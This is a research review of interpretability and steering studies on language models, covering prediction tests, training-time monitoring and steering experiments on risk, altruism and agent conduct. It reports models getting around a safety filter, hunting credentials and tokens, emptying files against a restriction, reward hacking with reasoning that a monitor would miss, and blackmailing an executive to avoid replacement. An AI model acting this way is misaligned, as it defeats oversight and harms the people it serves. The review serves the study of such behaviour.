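If reading tools reveal the causes of a model's behaviour, they should help an observer predict what would change it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tested this with a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). Unlike most earlier tests, it uses behaviours that nobody planted in the model.

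CHIVE collects 30 responses from a model to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, picks out unexpected behaviours and runs 5 to 15 experiments on each. In every experiment, it edits the prompt, collects another 30 responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. A judge model then scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

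In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. The function had inputs named max and min, but its code did not treat max as an upper limit. After the investigator renamed the inputs a and b, the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses.

The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by 50 points or more, counted it as false if the change was 15 points or less, and left out results in between. They also removed vague explanations, results that didn't repeat, and edits that changed several things at once, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

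A predictor agent saw the original transcript and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The tool was an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle, which is a language model that answers questions about activations. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
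|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved the predictions, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. The researchers got the same result with a second target model, Qwen3 8B, and with more tool calls. It held even after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night optimising each tool's prompts and settings.

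The predictors did use the interpretability tools, and in one example this misled a predictor. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, and Gemma made a tool call that looked up a channel named xqc, which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, as the investigator showed by changing that default. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions at this point were about famous streamers. The predictor had leaned towards the right answer with the transcript alone, but after seeing the descriptions it concluded that the default didn't matter.

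In other cases the NLA helped, and overall the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 more often predicted that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false claims.

Karvonen and colleagues think the tools fail because they show what is in the activations but not how it is connected. The outputs almost always described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the predictor could usually see both in the transcript. In a sample of 479 true claims, only three came with an NLA description stating that the edited part caused the behaviour. Weaker hints of a causal link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and added almost nothing to what the predictor could infer from the transcript.

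The same kinds of tools had done well in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a quirk into a model and asked an agent to find it. A planted quirk often appears in the activations as a concept with no obvious place in the conversation. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so finding it in the activations too adds little information.

The study has limits. The predictors could read activations but not steer or patch them, because that would have come close to running the experiment. Nobody knows how high a perfect predictor would score. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and more sophisticated ones may have clearer representations. The claims are also about edits to the prompt, so a tool could correctly identify an internal value that causes an action and still not help predict whether renaming a variable would change what the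 model does.

In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues discuss what the result means for system cards, the reports that AI companies publish about new models. In its system cards, Anthropic often uses reading tools to describe what a model believed, for example that it viewed a way around its permissions as legitimate. Such a finding is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it viewed the workaround as illegitimate, which the reading doesn't test. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims from such tools as only "suggestive evidence" and ideally checking them by changing the prompt or the activations. They also suggest separating what a tool revealed from what the transcript already showed.

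### What monitoring has found

Reading tools have still proved useful for searching large numbers of transcripts. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how the company monitored the model during training. Anthropic selected SAE features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and Anthropic discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. Staff then reviewed the most worrying groups.

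In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for the criteria that would determine its score while a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active. In another, features for snooping and for bypassing security were active as the model found an unapproved way to run commands. In a third, which resembles the disk example, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. While it was considering emptying them, a feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active.

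The model broke the restriction and emptied the files even though the guilt feature was active. The feature may have made this less likely without preventing it, or it may have had no effect, so its activity does not show that the model valued respecting the restriction. Even whether a feature makes a behavior more or less likely is hard to guess from when it is active. In separate steering experiments, strongly amplifying a feature for unsafe code made the model less likely to search for credentials.

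Two tools can also suggest different accounts of the same action. In the case behind the permissions example, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model planned a way around it. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, while a verbalizer described the workaround as legitimate. To reconcile the two, Anthropic proposes that the features track the act of getting around a check, without any judgement that doing so is wrong. This is plausible, but to test it, researchers would have to change the representation of legitimacy and see whether the model still tried the workaround.

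*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, applies probes to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. Goodfire computed the probe direction as the difference of mean activations on simple synthetic code examples. Three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, hacked in 50% to 96% of rollouts, depending on the model and benchmark. The probes caught cases that chain-of-thought monitors had missed.

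To check what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for the internet texts that activate it most. They include a passage about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests, so the direction probably doesn't track only a quirk of the code it was derived from. But it also activates when the model is just reading about cheating, so it may not represent an intention to cheat. Goodfire itself describes a signal that "accompanies" reward hacking. That is enough for a monitor if the signal stays reliable, but the monitor must also outperform simpler checks. In a test on a very small model, *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* found that probes detected hacks almost perfectly, but that simple checks of the output, such as string matching, worked just as well.

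### Unspoken beliefs

NLAs produced the earlier finding that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes represented a situation as a test without writing that it did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on 50 random tokens of each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any description mentioned a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Among 50 ordinary coding sessions, the method flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, awareness stayed level or fell. So the readings respond to things that should change the model's belief, but this doesn't show whether the belief changed what the model did.

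The timing of a reading can be evidence against a suspected cause. In one audit case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model was registering the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. But an NLA reads only one layer, so it could have missed an earlier plan.

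Researchers can also use NLAs to find hypotheses to test with other methods. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply. This led the researchers to training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. They may not have needed an NLA to think of this. Karvonen and colleagues described four behaviours from the NLA study, including this one, to two older Claude models. In every case, the models named the right cause within three guesses in at least six of ten attempts.

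Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used an NLA to intervene. In a toy task, the user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of one prompt token. They used the reconstructor to turn both versions of the description into activations, then added the difference to the model's activation at that token. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector instead.

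This is causal evidence, since changing the representation changed the choice. It shows that the edited representation is sufficient to shift the answer, but not how much the original representation contributed in an ordinary run. The model's behaviour in this task also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

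## Whether words and actions share an internal cause

If a single internal state causes the disk agent both to promise to ask before deleting files and to actually ask, changing that state should change both the promise and the action. Researchers can test this with steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs.

### How steering works

The most common recipe, contrastive activation addition, starts from pairs of examples that differ in one behaviour. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied it to seven behaviours in four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. For sycophancy, Raj took 900 prompts, each with a sycophantic answer and an opposite one, ran the model on both versions, and recorded the residual stream at the position of the answer. The steering vector is the average difference:

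v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here hᵢ⁺ is the activation for the sycophantic version of prompt i, hᵢ⁻ is the activation for the other version, and N is the number of pairs. Because both versions share a prompt, its topic mostly cancels out, and what remains should reflect the behaviour. The researcher rescales v to a standard length and adds a multiple of it to the residual stream x at a chosen layer:

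x′ = x + αv

The later layers then continue from x′ as if the model had computed it. A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative α pushes it away. The swing is the difference between the two outcomes.

The value of α means little by itself, since activations are far larger in some layers and models than in others. Raj therefore reports the dose as the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the residual stream. If the residual stream has a typical length of 100 and v has a length of 10, α = 2 gives a dose of 0.2. By this measure, Yap's tool-use vector had a dose of 12.8. Kocielnik and colleagues instead measure the dose in standard deviations of the model's own activations along the vector's direction, so a dose of 1 shifts each activation by about as much as it ordinarily varies between inputs.

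The effect of steering also depends on the layer. Raj's search selected layers 11 to 16 of 32 in three models and layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5. Steering at a poorly chosen layer can push the model away from the intended behaviour, as the standard vector did at most layers on three of the four tasks in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces much of the unreliability to the examples used to build the vector. If the differences between paired examples point in inconsistent directions, their average is a poor guide to the behaviour.

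A steering experiment needs controls for the disturbance that adding any large vector causes. The simplest is a random vector of the same length as the real one. Raj added two stricter controls. One was a vector rebuilt from the same examples after randomly swapping which member of each pair counted as positive. The other was a random vector scaled until it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. Across 109 combinations of model, behaviour, direction and steering strength, the real vectors shifted the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points, while all three controls had effects close to zero.

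Researchers also need to check that the steered model still works properly. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026), Qwen 2.5-7B steered at high doses gave reasons that didn't match its choices and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Standard benchmarks can miss such damage. Raj selected doses that reduced accuracy only slightly on three multiple-choice benchmarks, yet the steered models' scores on grade-school maths problems fell by about 10 points on average. A vector that works on multiple-choice questions may also fail when the model writes freely. Raj's sycophancy vectors still worked in open-ended answers, but steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both slightly increased hallucination.

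### One intervention, two measurements

In the common-cause test, a researcher applies the same vector at the same dose in two separate sessions, one where the model describes itself and one where it makes a decision. Separate sessions prevent the description from influencing the decision through the text. If the same disposition underlies both, a vector that strengthens it should change both.

Neither result alone shows whether words and actions share a cause. If the vector changes only the words or only the actions, it may have missed a disposition they share, so researchers have to try many vectors before they can conclude that there is no such disposition. If it changes both, it may be a mixture of two unrelated directions, like the parasite features in the arithmetic example.

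Kocielnik and colleagues ran the test on risk-taking in October 2026, with four open models from different developers (Ministral-3-8B, OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B). They measured behaviour with two gambling tasks that psychologists designed for people. In the Columbia Card Task, 32 cards lie face down and the model gives the number it would turn over. Most cards add points, but a loss card ends the round with a large penalty. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon adds money, all of which is lost if the balloon bursts. The model gives its number of pumps in advance.

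They used two questionnaires for self-report. In DOSPERT, respondents rate how likely they would be to do each of 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income at the horse races. BFI-44 has 44 statements about personality, none of which mentions risk. They scored the BFI-44 answers against the profile of human risk-takers, who tend to be outgoing and open to experience but low in conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism.

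They built directions in nine ways, which fall into four families:

- Task instructions (two methods) contrast prompts such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible" with cautious ones.
- Own choices (two methods) use no written description of risk. They compare the model's activations in rounds where it would turn over many cards with those in rounds where it would turn over few.
- Risk descriptions (three methods) contrast a bold person with a cautious one, for example someone who bets a large sum on a single hand of cards with someone who never gambles.
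- Personality profiles (two methods) contrast an outgoing, imaginative and careless person with the opposite type, without mentioning risk.

The researchers added each direction at several middle layers, at a dose of 1, and repeated the measurements under 20 conditions that varied the model's assigned role, the layers and how they built the vector. They compared every swing with those from eight random directions in the same model. An effect counted only if it went the intended way and was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average random swing. The table gives the median effects in the same units.

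| Family | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 on BFI-44, 33.4 on DOSPERT |
| Own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk descriptions | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Together, the descriptions and profiles shifted behaviour in none of their 40 combinations of method, model and task, but shifted self-report in 31 of the 40 matching combinations with questionnaires. Own-choice directions shifted behaviour in all 16 of their combinations and had little effect on self-report. Only task instructions often shifted both behaviour (11 of 16 combinations) and self-report (24 of 32).

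The figure of 42.1 looks large partly because random directions have little effect. On the card task, one of the own-choice methods typically produced a swing of 1.77 in log-odds, which means the odds of turning over more than half the cards were almost six times higher when the researchers added the vector than when they subtracted it. The same split between families appeared when the researchers analysed raw log-odds.

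Weak steering is unlikely to explain the split between self-reports and behaviour. When Kocielnik and colleagues raised the dose of the vectors built from descriptions to 8, a few individual combinations crossed the threshold, some of them towards caution, but the family averages for behaviour never did. The researchers also gave the models the original descriptions as prompts. These had a much stronger effect than a vector at a dose of 1, but they still mainly changed what the models reported about themselves.

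### Where the two directions differ

To see why behaviour and self-report diverged, Kocielnik and colleagues compared the directions geometrically. Directions that moved behaviour were nearly at right angles to those that moved self-report, while directions that moved the same thing were much more alike. The researchers then removed any component along the self-report families from the behaviour-moving vectors. The vectors kept 92% to 97% of their effect on behaviour, so that effect didn't depend on a small overlap with the self-report directions.

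That left the task instructions, which seemed to affect both. An instruction to flip as many cards as possible mentions risk but also asks for a large number. To separate the two, the researchers built 12 more directions for superficial features of the prompts and questionnaires. One contrasted "Always turn over many cards" with the same sentence about few cards, and it changed behavior in the card task more than the vector built from the full instruction to take risks.

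After the researchers removed these 12 directions, the task-instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour (95% confidence interval 18% to 47%). The average remaining effect did not cross the threshold at any dose. The vectors kept more of their effect on self-report, 64% to 66%. It therefore seems that they changed behaviour largely by pushing the model towards bigger numbers.

This correction may remove too much. In this game, taking a risk means turning over many cards, so removing the direction for "many" could also remove part of the disposition. Kocielnik and colleagues accept that such cues may belong to the intended policy. But the own-choice vectors kept 74% of their effect on behaviour after the same removal, so the correction doesn't remove everything that drives the choice.

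The separation also applies mainly to the vectors themselves. In another experiment, the researchers removed directions from the model's activations at every layer, which also blocks later computation that uses them. The losses were much larger, and own-choice vectors kept only 40% of their effect on behaviour when the researchers removed the other behaviour-moving or self-report directions. Two vectors can be at right angles when they enter the network and still rely on some of the same later steps. What those steps do is unclear. Some may just help the model produce a numerical answer and have nothing to do with risk.

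### Setting reported risk against enacted risk

If behaviour and self-report have separate controls, a researcher should be able to set them independently. Kocielnik and colleagues combined a behaviour direction B with a self-report direction S:

v = (1 − β)B + sβS

They rescaled the result to a standard length. The weight β ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and s was either 1 or −1. With s = 1, both parts push towards risk. With s = −1, adding the vector pushes the model to take more risk while reporting less risk, and subtracting it has the opposite effect.

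With s = 1, behaviour and self-report moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. With s = −1, they moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases overall (69% to 89% depending on the model). If B and S both acted through a single disposition, reversing S would only have weakened or reversed their combined effect, and behaviour and self-report would still have moved in the same direction.

These figures exclude Qwen and OLMo on DOSPERT, where the self-report direction had not shifted the questionnaire results. Including them lowers the overall rate of opposition from 77% to 70.5%. Raising β from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the rate of opposition from 66% to 87%, but reduced the effect on the card task from 42.4 to 8.8 standard deviations.

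Self-report and behaviour remained partly coupled. When a behaviour direction by itself also moved self-report the same way, it was harder to make the two move in opposite directions. Each additional standard deviation of this spillover lowered the rate of opposite movement by 3.8 percentage points. The coupling was strongest in Ministral and apparently absent in Qwen.

The 91% result also shows how the common-cause test can mislead. A single vector changed words and actions together, but the researchers had built it from two nearly unrelated parts. Researchers who reported only this success could easily have mistaken it for evidence of a shared disposition.

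### How far the result reaches

The four models are small by current standards, and the researchers needed open weights to steer them. What larger models say about themselves might be more tightly connected to what they do, or less, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

Risk-taking may also be an unusually bad place to look for a shared cause. Kocielnik and colleagues note that people's scores on behavioural risk tasks correlate only weakly with each other and with what people report about themselves. Similarly, the models' own-choice directions kept only 7% of their effect when the researchers moved them from one gambling task to the other. A direction that makes a model turn over more cards but barely affects how often it pumps a balloon is unlikely to represent the general appetite for risk that the questionnaires cover. Honesty might have a more unified representation, and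 an honest agent has a reason to be honest both about itself and in its work.

The decisions are also very different from tool calls, because the model picks a number in a single step, without reading files or getting results back. The researchers read the number from the probabilities of the possible answers instead of letting the model write. This is reasonable for the card task, where the model typically gave about 98% of its probability to valid answers. In the balloon task it gave them 4%, so the analysis compares answers that the model would rarely have written in that form.

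DOSPERT also differs from the other measures in how models responded to random directions. On the other measures, models that responded strongly to random directions also responded strongly to the real ones, which justifies using random swings as the unit. This relationship was nearly absent on DOSPERT, and the researchers consider the DOSPERT averages across models their weakest results. However, the finding that descriptions had no effect on behaviour doesn't depend on DOSPERT, and it held in every model.

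### Studies that found a connection

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a different result on risk itself. They optimised a single vector to make Gemma 3 12B choose the risky option, or the safe one, across many invented scenarios that never labelled the options as risky or safe. With the vector added, the model also identified itself as risky or safe, at least as well as a model fine-tuned on the same choices.

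Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that training on risky choices can strengthen a link between behaviour and self-report that is weak in the original model. This doesn't fully explain the optimised vector's effects, because the vector leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the original model's later layers must already be able to turn it into both a choice and a self-description. A more likely explanation is that varied scenarios produce a general direction for risk, while rounds of a single card game produce one specific to that game. Researchers could test this by building own-choice vectors from a wide range of decisions.

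*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to insecure code and a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen-2.5-Coder. With a vector optimised on training examples of such code, the model described its behaviour correctly in 87% of responses, compared with 85% after fine-tuning. These scores measure only self-descriptions, not how much insecure code the steered model wrote. The directions for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and a vector from one domain produced few correct self-descriptions in the other. A link between words and actions in one area is therefore weak evidence of a link in another.

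Both results could partly reflect word associations. Bozoukov and colleagues asked for one-word answers to questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" Wang and colleagues extracted a vector from a model fine-tuned to play safe, and found that the vector directly favoured words like "cautious" and "lowering". Such a vector might produce the right one-word answer without changing how the model represents itself. Questionnaires that avoid the vocabulary of risk, like BFI-44, would be a better test.

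Wang and colleagues also trained models to take risks only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. The models did this almost perfectly on new examples but were poor at reporting that they had a trigger.

*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) falls between the two positions. The researchers had Gemma-2-9B make 3,000 choices between gambles and fitted a vector that predicts its preferences from its activations. The vector changed the model's choices in four new gambles and its ratings of how risky 150 real-world activities are. A vector built from lists of words about risk and safety barely changed its choices, much as descriptions of risk-takers failed to change choices in Kocielnik and colleagues' study. But rating bungee jumping as dangerous isn't the same as describing oneself as cautious. The fitted vector also worked best at layer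 39 for choices and at layer 8 for ratings, so the researchers did not use an identical intervention for both.

### Other values and trained behaviours

Altruism comes closer to a moral value. Sun and Zhang built an altruism vector from answers to 50 moral dilemmas and used it to steer Qwen 2.5-7B in economic games. In one game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give another player. Steering raised its average gift from $15 to $55 and made its explanations kinder. When the other player had previously betrayed the model's trust, stronger steering with a forgiveness vector made the model's explanations sound more forgiving but reduced the amount it sent. Under strong steering, the model wrote about rebuilding confidence in small steps and sent about $30.

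In these games, the model gave its decision and its justification in the same response. One could have influenced the other through the text, so even the altruism result doesn't demonstrate a shared internal cause. The forgiveness result is more informative because the decisions and justifications diverged despite appearing together. It also shows a problem with using a language model as a judge, since the judge rated the cautious player as more forgiving because of what that player wrote.

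Researchers can also train a behaviour into a model, so that they know what a correct self-description would be. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) did this for three behaviours. While each model described itself, the researchers injected the trace that its trained behaviour had left in its activations, at the highest strength that kept the text coherent. Correct self-descriptions became more common for the behaviour involving German cities, but not for giving harmful advice about fish or telling obvious lies.

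Training can link two unrelated traits. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about fictional characters who each had two such traits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After this training, the models showed neither trait. But when the researchers then trained them only to explain science like Ducky, they also began to discourage friendships. Across three characters and two models, the second trait appeared in 23% to 93% of responses, and it never appeared in models that had not been trained on the documents. Steering the models towards one trait could also bring out the other, without the second round of training.

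Fine-tuning on other, similar traits rarely had this effect, so further training in general doesn't explain it. Both traits are ways of talking, so the experiment doesn't link a stated value to a tool call. But it shows that steering can reveal a connection when one exists, which makes the negative results on risk more informative. It also raises the possibility that developers could tie an agent's words to its actions by training it on documents in which a character both professes a value and acts on it. They would still need to test whether this produced one shared cause or two that usually occur together.

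Evidence on explicitly moral values is thinner. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models along directions for moral concerns and checked whether their answers shifted on a separate values questionnaire and a question about political ideology. Both outcomes are statements, so the study didn't test whether steering also changes actions. To apply the common-cause test to the disk agent's regard for a user's files, researchers would have to steer the agent with the same vector in two sessions, measuring how it describes itself in one and whether it asks or deletes in the other.

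## Steering agents: which internal states change what they do

Gambling games and questionnaires are very different from situations where an agent can delete files. A few experiments come closer to those situations by steering agents when they are about to do something serious and counting what they do. These experiments can show which internal states affect the action, including several that no agent would list among its values. They rarely measure how the agent describes itself, so they can't show whether its words and actions share a cause.

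### Destructive commands in coding sessions

The experiment closest to the disk example is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers searched internal transcripts of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for destructive actions, meaning operations that are hard or impossible to reverse and that the user had forbidden or not properly authorised. Examples include deleting files without being asked, overwriting another developer's work, and changing a live database when the user had only asked a question about it. The researchers cut each transcript just before the destructive action and had the model continue from there.

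In each continuation, the researchers checked whether the model wrote out reasoning and whether it made a destructive tool call. Reasoning generally made destructive calls less likely, apparently because it made the model more aware of the risks. The researchers then repeated the procedure while adding or subtracting vectors at every token. They tried vectors for many emotions, personality traits and SAE features that looked relevant, and three groups had reliable effects.

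| Vectors added | Reasoning | Destructive tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful personas, such as "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" | More | Fewer |

Anthropic describes the direction of these effects in the text but shows their size only in a bar chart. The results are therefore better evidence of which way each state pushes the agent than of how much of its restraint the state accounts for. Steering probably didn't produce these effects simply by damaging the agent, since positive and negative emotions had opposite effects.

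The effect of the positive emotions surprised the researchers, who suggest that these emotions push the model to act immediately, while negative ones make it stop and think, much as people in a low mood tend to ruminate. The comparison with people is speculative, but a researcher could test whether the vectors work through deliberation by giving every continuation the same reasoning and checking whether the vectors still change the command. If they do, deliberation cannot fully explain their effect.

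The "cautious" persona is the closest here to a value an agent might profess. Adding it reduced destruction, so it passes a test of sufficiency. But the measured outcomes, reasoning and destructive calls, don't show whether the persona made the agent careful about destructive commands or hesitant in general.

The researchers also studied transcripts without steering, comparing the steps before a destructive call with the steps before the model stopped to think in otherwise similar transcripts. Positive emotions were more active before the destructive calls, and negative emotions and careful personas were less active. We would expect this pattern if these states also influence the agent in ordinary sessions. All of this work used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which took destructive actions more often than the final version.

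### Why a feature for wrongdoing is not simply a brake

Suppose a researcher finds a feature in the disk agent that is active when the agent considers deleting files without permission. Even if the feature looks like the agent's conscience, the steering results for Mythos Preview show that the researcher can't safely assume that strengthening it would prevent deletions or that weakening it would allow more.

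In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and push a signed commit (a code change with a cryptographic signature). The model lacked the credentials to sign it and said so. The user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for access tokens, read the code that handled credentials, and tried to extract tokens from the memory of the program supervising it. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during much of this, and was most active when the model suggested tools for reading the memory.

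Anthropic reran this case at a range of steering strengths. Subtracting the feature reduced the search for credentials because the model no longer considered searching and worked on the task by ordinary means. Adding the feature at moderate strength also reduced the search, but the model called the task unsafe and refused to continue. The researchers might have concluded that the feature causes misconduct if they had only subtracted it, or that it prevents misconduct if they had only added it.

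In other settings, steering moderately towards a feature for some transgression made the transgression more common, but steering harder made the model refuse instead. The researchers think such features represent both the forbidden act and its wrongness, so that weak steering activates only the idea of the act, while strong steering also triggers a refusal. They cite as evidence that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the unsafe-code feature are all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". The similarity is slight, though, at 0.13 for those three, where 1 means the same direction.

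The same caution applies to the guilt feature that was active while the model emptied files it could not delete. To find out whether the feature was restraining the model, a researcher would have to strengthen and weaken it by several amounts and read what the model did instead. Deletions could fall because the model asks the user or because deleting never comes up, and these are very different results.

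It also complicates the earlier definition of causal involvement, under which weakening the representation of a value should make violations more likely. A representation of the user's claim on the files could fail this test and still affect the action, if the agent needs it both to recognise the recordings as worth deleting carefully and to hold back. It would then be reasonable to conclude that the representation affects the action, but not that the agent acts from the value.

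Training can also change what a feature does. The researchers compared versions of the model from different stages of post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and found that the causal effects of individual features often differed between versions. They had difficulty attributing changes in behaviour to particular internal representations, and had more success searching the training data for commands that matched the behaviour. A developer who verifies that a feature restrains one version of an agent therefore needs to test it again in the next.

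### Desperation, calm and blackmail

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the largest published effects of steering on an agent's conduct. The study used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 171 emotion words. For each emotion, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, showing a character who feels the emotion without naming it. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed directions that varied a lot in neutral text, since these could carry information unrelated to emotion.

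The resulting vectors affect what the model says it prefers. The model chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and its choices determined a chess-style rating for each activity. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

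One experiment tested whether emotion vectors also affect actions. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from company emails that a new AI system will soon replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. The steering strength below is given as a fraction of the residual stream's typical length.

| Steering at strength 0.05 | Runs with blackmail |
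|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

The researchers raised the rate of blackmail by adding a vector and lowered it by subtracting the same one, which would be unlikely if steering merely disrupted the model. The model's reasoning also changed to match the emotion. In one run steered toward "desperate", the model concluded that threatening Kyle was its only chance to survive.

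A lower blackmail rate does not necessarily mean that the agent behaves better. When steered more strongly away from "calm", the agent often emailed the whole company about the affair. This did not count as blackmail, because Kyle had no chance to prevent it, but it was hardly better conduct. Steering toward "angry" raised the blackmail rate at low strength and reduced it at high strength, when the agent was more likely to expose Kyle in a rage than to use the secret as leverage.

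Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect does not depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant. Adding "calm" reduced misconduct here, while "peaceful" and "relaxed" increased it in the coding sessions with Mythos Preview. Both the models and the actions differed. An agent can delete a branch of code without thinking, but in the blackmail scenario it writes out its reasoning first and has to reason its way to the threat. Calm may remove both the hesitation that prevents a careless command and the urgency that leads to a threat. Consistent with this, subtracting "nervous" made blackmail more common and left fewer moral reservations in the model's reasoning. Showing that a state restrains one kind of action is therefore poor evidence that it restrains another.

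Sofroniew and colleagues found similar effects on reward hacking. They gave the model seven programming tasks whose tests it could not pass honestly. The model cheated about 5% of the time when they subtracted "desperate" at strength 0.1, and about 70% of the time when they added it at the same strength. Over the same range for "calm", the rate fell from about 65% to about 10%.

In one task, the model had to add up lists of numbers within an unrealistic time limit. It could pass by noticing that the test lists were regular sequences and using a formula that would give wrong answers for other lists. It did this in 30% of unsteered runs, in every run when steered towards "desperate" at strength 0.05, and in none when steered away from it at the same strength. Steering away from "calm" left signs of emotion in the text, such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT.", but steering towards "desperate" left none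 in the reasoning the researchers examined. That reasoning read like an ordinary search for a faster method, so a monitor reading it would have missed the internal state that made the model more likely to cheat.

The same emotion vector is active whether the agent, a user or a character in a story has the emotion, so adding the "desperate" vector throughout a run might change how the model represents Kyle's position as well as its own. This is similar to the problem of distinguishing honesty as a topic from honesty as a commitment. The experiment shows that representations of desperation can cause blackmail, but not whether the desperation represented is the agent's own.

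### Blackmail in a smaller model

An independent researcher ran a version of the blackmail scenario on Gemma 3 12B, an open model, which blackmailed the executive in 67% of unsteered runs. The experiment is a useful check because the researcher controlled for disruption and counted how often the output still made sense.

The researcher trained probes to distinguish runs that would end in blackmail from runs that would not, using 83 clear cases of blackmail and a matched set without it. The probes could not reliably separate the two when the model first noticed its leverage, but by the end of its reasoning they could, with an AUROC of about 0.74. Steering the model along the direction the probes had found barely changed its behavior. The blackmail rate stayed between 53% and 60% at all three layers tested, which is within the noise. An earlier version of the experiment had seemed to work until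 steering in a random direction at the same strength reduced blackmail just as much.

Removing the direction from every layer reduced blackmail to 0%, but only because the model could no longer write an email. All of its outputs were gibberish. Removing random directions also broke the model in three of five attempts.

A direction built from 20 pairs of sentences that contrasted desperation with calm did better.

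| Steering | Blackmail | Coherent output |
|---|---|---|
| Strong push towards calm | 0% | 73% |
| Mild push towards calm | 13% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Mild push towards desperation | 80% | 80% |
| Strong push towards desperation | 0% | 7% |
| Strong push in four random directions | 0% | 0% |

The drop to 13% without any loss of coherence is good evidence that calm reduces blackmail in this model. The rise from 67% to 80% is much weaker evidence, because each condition had only 15 to 20 runs, and with 15 runs the rise amounts to two more cases of blackmail. The random directions were tested only at the strong setting, so the best result has no control at the same strength.

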